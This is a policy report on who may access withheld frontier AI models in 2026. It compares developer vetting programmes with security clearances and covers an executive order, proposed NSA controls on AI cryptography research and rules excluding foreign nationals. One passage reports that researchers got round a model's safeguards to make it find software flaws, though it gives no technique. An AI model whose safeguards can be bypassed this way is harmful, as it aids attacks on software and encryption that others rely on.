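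Anthropic has also found a way to serve people it hasn't vetted. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argued that the greatest danger comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model, and that someone who only receives a finished patch can do much less harm. Anthropic therefore built Mythos into a scanning tool that reads a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The argument is sound for a hospital that needs its software repaired, and such a customer needs much less vetting. But the tool doesn't help evaluators, who have to steer the model to learn what it will do.

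### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners.

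The government gets access first, then trusted partners, then everyone else. Partners get access to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The order does not list independent study of the model as a purpose. Researchers appear once in this part of the order, which lets officials share the results of the classified tests with them "as appropriate". That would give researchers an assessment of the model but not access to it.

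The order sets no standard for choosing partners and doesn't require them to have a clearance, a background check or citizenship. The government's own access does come with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order also left the term "covered frontier model" undefined, and that a voluntary scheme could have gaps if major developers stayed out.

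On paper, a developer can refuse, because the order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't have imposed a permit system without Congress or an existing statute, and the order relies on neither. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company or researcher left off the list has no claim under it.

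### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unpublished list

The administration began choosing users before the framework was finished. On June 26, after officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company restricted it to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI thought such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI called the preview a temporary step and expected a broader release within weeks. De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the restricted rollout lasted two weeks.

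In 2026 the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, two weeks after an export directive had forced the company to withdraw it. More than 100 companies and institutions would get the model, but it was unclear which ones, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An approved power company could use the model to look for security flaws in its own software, but the release was not meant for university groups that wanted to study how the model behaved.

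In July the government's role appeared to become routine. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report, which cited two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software flaws, would handle the approvals. A White House official disputed this, saying that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts may be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company that has just seen the government force a competitor's models offline might agree to a list without being ordered to.

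By the autumn, companies that wanted to join the White House's AI whitelist still did not know how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership was highly sought after and reported that people outside the administration knew little about it. The White House had reportedly settled the framework in August without publishing it. Conner's (2026) Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

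### Compared with a clearance

The table sets the developers' programmes and the government's partner list beside an ordinary clearance for a contractor's employee.

| Point | Clearance | Developers' programmes | Government partner list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Thirteen guidelines, in detail | General factors and account requirements | None |
| Who decides | An agency's adjudicator | The developer | The administration, with the developer |
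| Depth of check | Records, and interviews at higher levels | Identity and intended use; for biology, the employer's controls | Unknown |
| Time taken | 243 days for Top Secret, 197 for Secret | Anthropic aims for seven business days | Unknown |
| Appeal | Written reasons and a review | OpenAI's support staff can't change a failed verification | No enforceable right under the order |
| Portability | Moves within the Defense Department in up to two days | Each developer checks again | Possibly one list for several developers |

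Developers' checks are much faster than security clearances, but the clearance system protects applicants better in almost every respect. It is harder to judge which vetting is more thorough. A clearance investigation looks into a person's finances, family and past, which helps identify someone a foreign state might recruit. Developers' checks would be unlikely to detect such a person. But developers ask what the applicant wants to do with the model, which an adjudicator has no reason to ask, and can then monitor whether the applicant does it. Clearances do little to prevent misuse by the researcher, so a light check with good monitoring may well be the better safeguard against it.

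The weakest point of the developers' programmes is that one company's approval doesn't carry over to another. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described passing Anthropic's check instantly and then failing OpenAI's, even though the outside service that examined the identity documents had accepted them. This is one person's complaint, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't disclose. Still, the burden would grow with the number of developers, since an evaluator who compares models from four companies needs four approvals and has to keep them all until the study ends.

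The government's list could in principle solve this, since one approval might give a researcher access to several companies' models. But a refusal would also apply across companies. At present, a researcher whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, which is a crude substitute for an appeal. A single list with no published reasons would remove that option.

### Whether speed excuses informality

The best defence of quick, informal selection is that the danger grows faster than any formal process can respond. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it argued that AI abilities were likely to advance substantially within months, so defenders had to start at once. Later events partly support this argument. The Next Web reported that in July, about three months after Glasswing began, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent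 benchmark. That benchmark wasn't necessarily about hacking, but the result suggests that the defenders' head start may be as short as three months, less than half the time it takes to get a Top Secret clearance.

De Mooy, writing in Tech Policy Press, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. But De Mooy objects to the list of approved organisations. Roughly 100 had access in August, and the government had published no eligibility criteria. De Mooy calls this industrial policy without accountability, and predicts that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on the list.

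De Mooy also argues that such a process need not be secret. For decades, export rules have set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise keep their AI tests secret and publish a rule on who may apply. The need for speed is a weak objection to this proposal. Writing down the criteria takes time once, and should then make each decision faster because people who plainly don't qualify will stop applying. Anthropic publishes the outline of its programme and aims to answer applicants in a week and a half.

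Other critics, from both sides of American politics, doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, made much the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the administration had hired none of the experts the work requires and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system". If Khan is right, the selection was informal because nobody had prepared for it, not because it was done quickly.

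The developers' choices drew a milder version of the same criticism. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new centre of power, in which the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Government approval of the lists left that power in place and added a second party whose reasons are even harder to discover.

### A record made of companies

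Nearly all of those admitted to the strongest models under these schemes were companies. A bank or a software maker has a security team, assets and a reputation to lose, and a contract that the developer can enforce. The events of 2026 are good evidence that a developer can admit about 200 such organisations within a few months, and that the government can influence which ones it admits without a licensing law. They provide little evidence about admitting individuals, who have much less to lose and may have no employer to watch them.

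Even if none of the 200 Glasswing organisations misused Mythos, a true misuse rate of 1.5 percent would be hard to rule out, because at that rate a group of 200 would have no cases about one time in 20. Among 2,000 researchers, the same rate would mean about 30 who misused their access. This assumes that researchers are as trustworthy as the companies Anthropic picked, and that somebody would have noticed any misuse.

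Individuals appear in the record mainly in the lower tiers, such as Daybreak Blue, and much of what the public knows about their experience comes from people who lost access in August. OpenAI and Anthropic could supply much better evidence, because they know whom they approved, what each applicant told them and, from their logs, what many of those people then did. If a developer published how many applicants it refused and how many approved users it later caught misusing their access, researchers would have a rough measure of how well its check works, which nobody has for background investigations.

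## Cryptography: two attempts to put outside research under NSA control

In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering a rule that would require security clearances for some research with AI models on cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, even if the research involved no government secrets. The NSA had tried to control outside research on codes once before, in the late 1970s, when professors and graduate students were doing the work. That dispute ended in a voluntary scheme that did not require clearances.

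### The dispute of the 1970s

Governments did most of the serious work on codes until the 1970s, when university researchers, notably at Stanford and MIT, published ciphers that let strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the NSA's concerns. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency would struggle to break, or notice that their existing codes were weak. Published work might also help them attack American codes, and some American coding equipment dated from soon after the Second World War.

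In a 1977 letter that gave only his home address, NSA employee Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at a forthcoming symposium could break arms export law. The institute held the symposium anyway, but some graduate students let their faculty advisers present their papers. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that Stanford's lawyers had told one student that the university might not pay for a student's legal defense as it would for a professor's. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency was suppressing scholarship, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

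The government also took official action. When George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face two years in prison. It didn't tell him why, for how long or how he could appeal. It also issued a secrecy order to three engineers in Seattle for a cheap voice scrambler. The office lifted both orders in 1978, after protests.

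The NSA also tried to influence who paid for research. In 1980 Inman objected to two grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, co-inventors of the RSA cipher, had submitted to the National Science Foundation. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men ask the NSA for support instead. The foundation funded them itself, but told Adleman to report anything that might need classifying and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a milder version. The university already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

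The NSA had little legal support for controlling outside research. Justice Department lawyers concluded in a 1978 memorandum that the government could not constitutionally use arms export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, but it made a compulsory system look risky.

### Voluntary review

In 1980, at Inman's request, the American Council on Education convened a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group that included the NSA's general counsel. The NSA wanted a law making it a crime to publish certain cryptologic information without a licence. Pierce points out that the agency had not defined that information.

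The group rejected a compulsory system, partly because its members, who had neither sought nor received clearances, couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. With clearances, they could have examined the NSA's evidence, but they couldn't have explained to other researchers what had persuaded them.

In 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and, where possible, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-person committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

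By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found national security problems in two, which it resolved with the other parties. Pierce called the scheme a failure and quoted the writer James Bamford's judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that the review was still operating in the 1990s, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting chill on academic work.

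Bamford seems to have exaggerated, judging by the number of papers. The field had a few dozen researchers and published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the NSA had probably seen a quarter or more of its output. But a count of papers leaves out people who stayed away from the subject, and Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down a foundation grant for fear of NSA control.

The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through, and that this would become more likely as private companies drew more people into the field. A voluntary scheme handles routine papers well, but it cannot guarantee catching a blockbuster.

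### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Inman became deputy director of the CIA and extended the argument to other sciences. In a January 1982 speech, he urged scientists to accept some restraint on publication and warned that the government might otherwise impose it. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, took up the dispute. Its report, published later that year, concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

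The panel accepted controls only in a grey area, where a technology was moving quickly from basic science to application, had identifiable military uses and would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit. The United States also had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel recommended considering "this mechanism", apparently the voluntary review of cryptography papers, in future cases that met the right preconditions. Wallerstein considered cryptography unusual because the field was tiny, problem papers were rare, and the agency reviewing them understood the subject.

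President Reagan turned the general principle into policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded research, the government should classify it, and the only other restrictions allowed are those imposed by statute. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed the policy in 2001. No president appears to have withdrawn it since, but one could replace it at any time without asking Congress.

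NSDD-189 gives AI companies little protection because it covers federally funded research in universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and distinguishes this from proprietary research. It probably covers a professor who uses a public model to study ciphers on a federal grant, but it does not cover a company that spends its own money to test an unreleased model and keeps the results to itself.

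### The pause of 2026

The NSA's new concern arose from the developers' own reports. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

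On December 6 Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all paused their cryptography research. Geo News republished the story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said Google's research nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. OpenAI's pause was also recent.

The sources also described three rules that the NSA had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking findings first. Developers would limit customers' use of models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

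Reuters could not determine whether the government intended these as formal requirements, how it would impose them or which agency would police them. It also could not determine how widely the NSA planned to apply them, or how the NSA would enforce the one on clearances. Reuters noted that the government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

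This uncertainty matters for outside researchers because "people in the AI industry" could mean only the developers' own staff, or it could include an evaluation group that tests how well a model breaks codes. Such a group would need a sponsor, and few have one. Even without a clearance rule, evaluators may find this kind of testing harder. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced stronger safeguards on both companies' commercial and internal models, to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

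The legal basis for compulsory clearances is also unclear. The executive order on classification lets officials classify cryptology, but only information that the government owns or controls. No statute makes cryptographic discoveries secret as soon as they are made, as one does for nuclear weapons data. The secrecy law that the Patent Office used against Davida covers private inventions, but only when somebody applies for a patent. The companies could accept the rules by agreement, and their pauses suggest that a request from the NSA may be enough.

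### Altman's support and the cryptographers' objections

In a podcast broadcast on the day of the Reuters report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who could see such work and when. In June, OpenAI had objected to letting the government choose the company's customers in the long term, but Altman described encryption as something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it.

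The best argument for his position is that a company shouldn't decide alone when to reveal a weakness that affects every bank and government. The NSA is also better equipped than other agencies to judge such a finding. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test leading models and handle an encryption crisis. He approved of how the government and the companies had cooperated, and reported that the request to pause was partly due to intelligence officials' fear that China would steal the work.

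Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Most other complaints from researchers have come through Reuters' anonymous sources, who said the halt had frustrated cryptographers and AI researchers. One source said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to see it. The joint statement cites the eminent cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

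In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Castro (2026) argues that restricting the search for weaknesses in encryption would leave American consumers, businesses and government more exposed. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed. If only cleared people may try with the best tools, everyone else has less reason to trust the cipher.

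The NSA both makes and breaks codes, which makes that problem worse, because an agency that sees a weakness first may want to use it before anyone repairs it. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's remark that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." Castro gives the example of documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which exposed the agency's secret efforts to undermine cryptographic protections, including its influence on a federal standard for generating keys that NIST later withdrew.

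Secrecy has already made outside scrutiny harder. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know about the unpublished findings are sworn to secrecy. He added that academic cryptographers have largely been silent. Anyone who spoke publicly would risk losing access to the most important development in their field. On November 30, by contrast, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards. Within about a week, outside cryptographers had assessed it and found it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

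### Who had the capability and who else could get it

In the 1970s the NSA was ahead of outside researchers in most respects. It had classified techniques, computers and a large staff of mathematicians, and it feared that a few dozen academics would catch up. In 2026 the AI companies had the capability and the government learned about it from them, so the NSA needs outsiders' cooperation more than it did in 1980. But three companies are easier to deal with than a scattered profession that routinely publishes its work, and these three have large commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

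The skill also used to exist only in people, and keeping track of the few dozen who had it was feasible, whether or not it was wise. A model that can find weaknesses in ciphers could give some of that skill to anyone allowed to use it, which explains why the NSA wants limits on customers as well as clearances for staff. The limits on customers probably matter more, because clearing a developer's researchers would not stop a customer from prompting the model to find weaknesses. Effective limits on the model would work whether or not the customer was loyal.

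Outside researchers have sometimes rediscovered secret mathematics within a few years and sometimes only after much longer. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out essentially the RSA cipher in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but Rivest, Adleman and their colleague Adi Shamir found it independently in 1977. Outsiders took longer to find differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974, when they were working on a federal encryption standard with the NSA's advice, but academics did not publish it until about 1990.

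Secrecy gave governments a lead of about four years in one case and about 15 in the other, when rivals had only human mathematicians. The lead would probably be shorter now. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within a few months, so a third developer with a similar model might too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the 90-day estimates are for models in general, and a Chinese company might be much further behind in cryptography, or ahead.

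The 2026 findings easily meet the Corson panel's conditions on speed and military use. It is doubtful that the United States is the only source, as the panel also required, and each foreign model release makes this more doubtful. The government also announced on December 2 that AI companies had found something, so foreign laboratories now know that the search is worth the money.

### What a clearance does for a secret that fits in someone's head

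Clearances suit this case better than they suit most work with withheld models, because the harm the NSA fears is theft on behalf of a foreign state. Someone who steals a model's weights has to move a very large file past the developer's monitoring. A mathematical idea may fit on a few pages or in the researcher's memory, so logs and locked-down computers protect it less, and the researcher's character matters more.

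Cleared people sometimes betray such secrets. In 1960 two NSA cryptologists defected to the Soviet Union, and a Defense Department official reportedly called it possibly the worst breach since Klaus Fuchs betrayed the secrets of the atomic bomb. Once the two had defected, there was no way to take back what they knew. Even the best screening would only prevent leaks from the people screened, and would not delay a rival who found the same result independently.

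The waiting time is a more immediate problem. A researcher who applied for a Top Secret clearance on December 7, 2026, and waited the average 243 days would receive it on August 7, 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to stronger encryption in the first half of 2027. Unless the NSA used interim clearances or people who were already cleared, researchers would start looking for weaknesses after the companies had finished that move. Many of the researchers who know the models best are foreign nationals and would need an exemption before they could begin.

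A first look by the NSA doesn't require anyone to be cleared, at least when the researcher already knows the finding. It resembles the 1981 review, but that review had protections missing from what is publicly known of the new proposal: a promise of prompt replies, reasons where feasible, an appeals committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority, and the right to publish anyway. A fixed deadline like the science foundation's 60 days would be worth adding, because otherwise the NSA could keep a weakness for its own use by never finishing its review.

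The NSA would also have to define "sensitive" work narrowly. Pierce compares voluntary censorship schemes in the United States and finds that two broad ones, during the First World War and in the 1950s, largely failed. By contrast, the Office of Censorship, established in 1941, issued a short code that named the kinds of military information to withhold, and the press generally complied. A rule that named widely used ciphers and covered only practical attacks on them might get the same cooperation. A rule that covered all AI-assisted cryptography would also restrict the researchers who test whether the replacement ciphers are safe.

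## Foreign nationals: who would be shut out

Many of the researchers who know withheld models best are not US citizens, so a clearance rule like the one the NSA was considering would exclude them regardless of their record. Executive Order 12968 allows agencies to clear only citizens, "with limited exceptions" (Congressional Research Service, *Security Clearance Process*, 2016).

### The exception for non-citizens

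A Limited Access Authorization lets a non-citizen see specified classified information without holding a clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations allows one only if the person has rare skills that a particular government contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must also approve. The authorization covers information only up to the Secret level, and never nuclear weapons data, intelligence, communications security material or anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's country.

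These exclusions rule out most of the classified work an AI evaluator might do. Foreign nationals can't see nuclear weapons data, where the case for classified test questions is strongest. The NSA's tests of hacking ability would probably draw on intelligence or communications security material, which foreign nationals can't see either.

The procedure is demanding even for work that qualifies. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the employer must first get an export licence or a written decision that the information may be disclosed. The applicant then goes through the same investigation as someone seeking Top Secret access, but gets only Secret access to one project, and the authorisation ends when the project does. Non-citizens can't get interim authorisation while they wait.

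The best evidence of how this works in practice is old. *Guidance for Employing Foreign Citizen Scientists and Engineers* (Balakrishnan, Howieson and Lee, 2013), a study of military laboratories for the White House science office, found that one authorisation had taken about 18 months. None of the 17 non-citizens hired by the Naval Research Laboratory since 2003 had an authorisation, but the laboratory had never applied for one. This suggests that the option seemed remote, but doesn't show how often officials refuse. Even non-citizens who would see nothing classified faced security reviews, one of which lasted five years. The Defense Department required its components to report every authorisation in effect each year, so it should know the total, but it doesn't appear to publish it.

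The other route is citizenship, which usually takes five years after permanent residence. Balakrishnan and colleagues reported that Indian and Chinese graduates could wait eight years or more for permanent residence in one common visa category, so more than 20 years could pass between a degree and citizenship.

### Clearances from allied governments

A researcher from an allied country may already have a clearance at home, but the United States doesn't convert it into an American one. DCSA asks the other government to confirm it for a particular purpose. For example, if a cleared American company wants a Norwegian employee to work on a NATO contract, the NATO contracting authority must write a letter stating the need, Norway must confirm the clearance, and the company's security officer must brief the employee. The employee can then see NATO information for that contract only.

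One arms-export exemption is more generous. *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows some British and Australian citizens who also hold another nationality to receive classified defence items without a further licence. They must hold a clearance equivalent to at least Secret from the American, British or Australian government, and must belong to or work for an organisation that the rules already recognise.

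These arrangements suit an engineer whose firm has a part in a joint defence project. An independent researcher has no defence contract and usually no home clearance to recognise, because Britain, like the United States, won't vet people for a clearance without a sponsor. A developer also can't use the confirmation procedure to check a British visitor to an unclassified project. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute are better placed because their government employer can sponsor them and negotiate access for them.

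### How many researchers this affects

The usual figure is that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET took the 100 most published AI researchers at US institutions from 2010 to 2021, the 100 most cited, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines output and citations. That gave 217 people in all, after overlaps. CSET then searched CVs, biographies and other public sources for signs that each person had come from abroad or studied there. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and nine from Taiwan.

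A citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70 percent of these people, because that figure includes Americans who took a degree abroad and immigrants who have since become citizens. CSET makes no claim about anyone's legal status. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, so many of the immigrants have probably naturalised. People who test withheld models are likely to be younger, so fewer of the immigrants among them will have had time to naturalise.

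MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, classified researchers by where they earned their first degree. By that measure, China produced 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 and the United States 18 percent, according to Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*. Among leading researchers working in the United States, the share with Chinese first degrees rose from 27 percent in 2019 to 38 percent in 2022, when 37 percent had American ones (VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*).

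MacroPolo's *US AI research landscape* also reports that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States, but this is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If China trained 47 percent of top researchers and 72 percent of those had moved to America, they would make up about 34 percent of the world's top researchers. Since they are 38 percent of the top researchers in America, the country would have to employ nearly nine-tenths of the world's total. That can't be right, because two of the ten leading institutions were Chinese universities. The 72 percent probably describes a broader group.

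These studies cover academics and company researchers in general. No evaluation organisation appears to publish its staff's nationalities, which would be the most useful data here. The nearest evidence is from developers. When Meta named the first 11 researchers for its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all were immigrants and seven came from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

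Even if only a modest share of outside researchers were non-citizens, the citizenship rule would exclude far more people than the background check. If a quarter of 2,000 researchers were not citizens, the rule would exclude 500 before anyone looked at their records. If adjudicators then refused 2 percent of the other 1,500, as they do in the Defense Department's cases, they would turn away about 30.

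### The order of June 12

The government tried a nationality rule on two AI models in 2026. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" in the world access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws.

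Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., and it took effect immediately. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Sorting users by passport would not have matched the order. Export law's definition of "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and refugees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as covering any "foreign national." Following that description would have shut out thousands of people whom Lutnick's letter did not cover.

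On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Access now depended on a person's employer, so a Chinese engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 but a British engineer at a London bank could not. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

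The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what the company had changed about access by foreign nationals. Anthropic may not have needed to change that access, since a method of getting round safeguards works as well for Americans as for foreign nationals.

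The episode is weaker evidence about small research programmes, because a developer can't check the passports of hundreds of millions of customers overnight but could easily ask 2,000 named researchers for theirs. It does show how many useful people a nationality rule can affect. Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and under the order the institute would have needed a licence to keep testing them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* concluded that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government chooses.

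The order's legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its source code or technology, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict people of every nationality, a use the law firm calls unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

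### Deemed exports and screening by contacts

Lutnick's letter built on an older rule about "deemed exports", which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence to show a design to an Indian engineer in its own office.

This rule can affect AI evaluators even when the model itself is not under export controls. Khawam and Schnabel point out in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that a test for chemical or nuclear dangers may lead the model to reveal controlled technology to the person running it. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of partner countries can sometimes use an exception, but Chinese nationals have no comparable one. Under the stricter arms-export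 rules, the policy is to refuse licences for them.

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to judge people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. They base this on a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for foreign companies that receive unclassified American defence technology and employ people from third countries. Such a company can rely on a clearance from the host government or do its own screening of the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, which include China and Iran. These contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business ties, a home there, or a salary from there. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to American officials on request.

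Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone under this rule, but substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries create a presumption of risk. Employees who pass the screening must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under guidance from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (2011), they must also promise to report any approach from a restricted country. The Directorate says companies need to screen only employees who will have access to the technology and lack a host-government clearance.

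The main argument for this approach is that excluding foreigners would send good researchers to America's competitors, especially China, which actively recruits them. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models, until companies objected. Lesser measures may also drive people away. Several Chinese engineers and researchers told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of friends and colleagues.

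Khawam and Schnabel would still have companies check some people much more deeply than others, depending on their access. They would also like the government to do the counterintelligence checks under NSPM-11. California law gives job applicants the right to a copy of certain background reports, and an employer cannot reasonably show a candidate its suspicions about foreign spying. If the government kept the sensitive information and gave the company only a recommendation, the company would have nothing to disclose.

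Contact-based screening also depends heavily on honest answers, which someone like Linwei Ding might not give. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have passed this kind of screening and then handed over technology.

A careless screener could also turn it back into a nationality rule. Anyone who grew up in China and still phones home has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The 2011 guidance is narrower, because it concerns relationships with people who pose a risk of diverting technology, but a nervous employer may ignore the distinction. A developer that applied the broad reading to everyone would flag many Americans too. CSET found that leading researchers in the United States, whatever their background, collaborated with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country.

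### Pressure from a home government

The best security argument for considering nationality is that a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, even those who mean no harm, and a background check can't detect pressure that hasn't started yet. The government can refuse to renew a passport or threaten a relative. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Chinese officials have pursued people on American soil. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men of stalking over a campaign to make a New Jersey resident return to China. The organisers had flown the man's elderly father to the United States to deliver a threat.

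However, Beijing wanted to prosecute that man, not to obtain technology from him. Coercion is also rare in the American espionage files, but those files are a poor guide because they cover Americans, who are generally less exposed to pressure from a foreign government. The risk is real, but nobody appears to have counted how often governments coerce foreign scientists in the United States, and victims have good reason to keep quiet.

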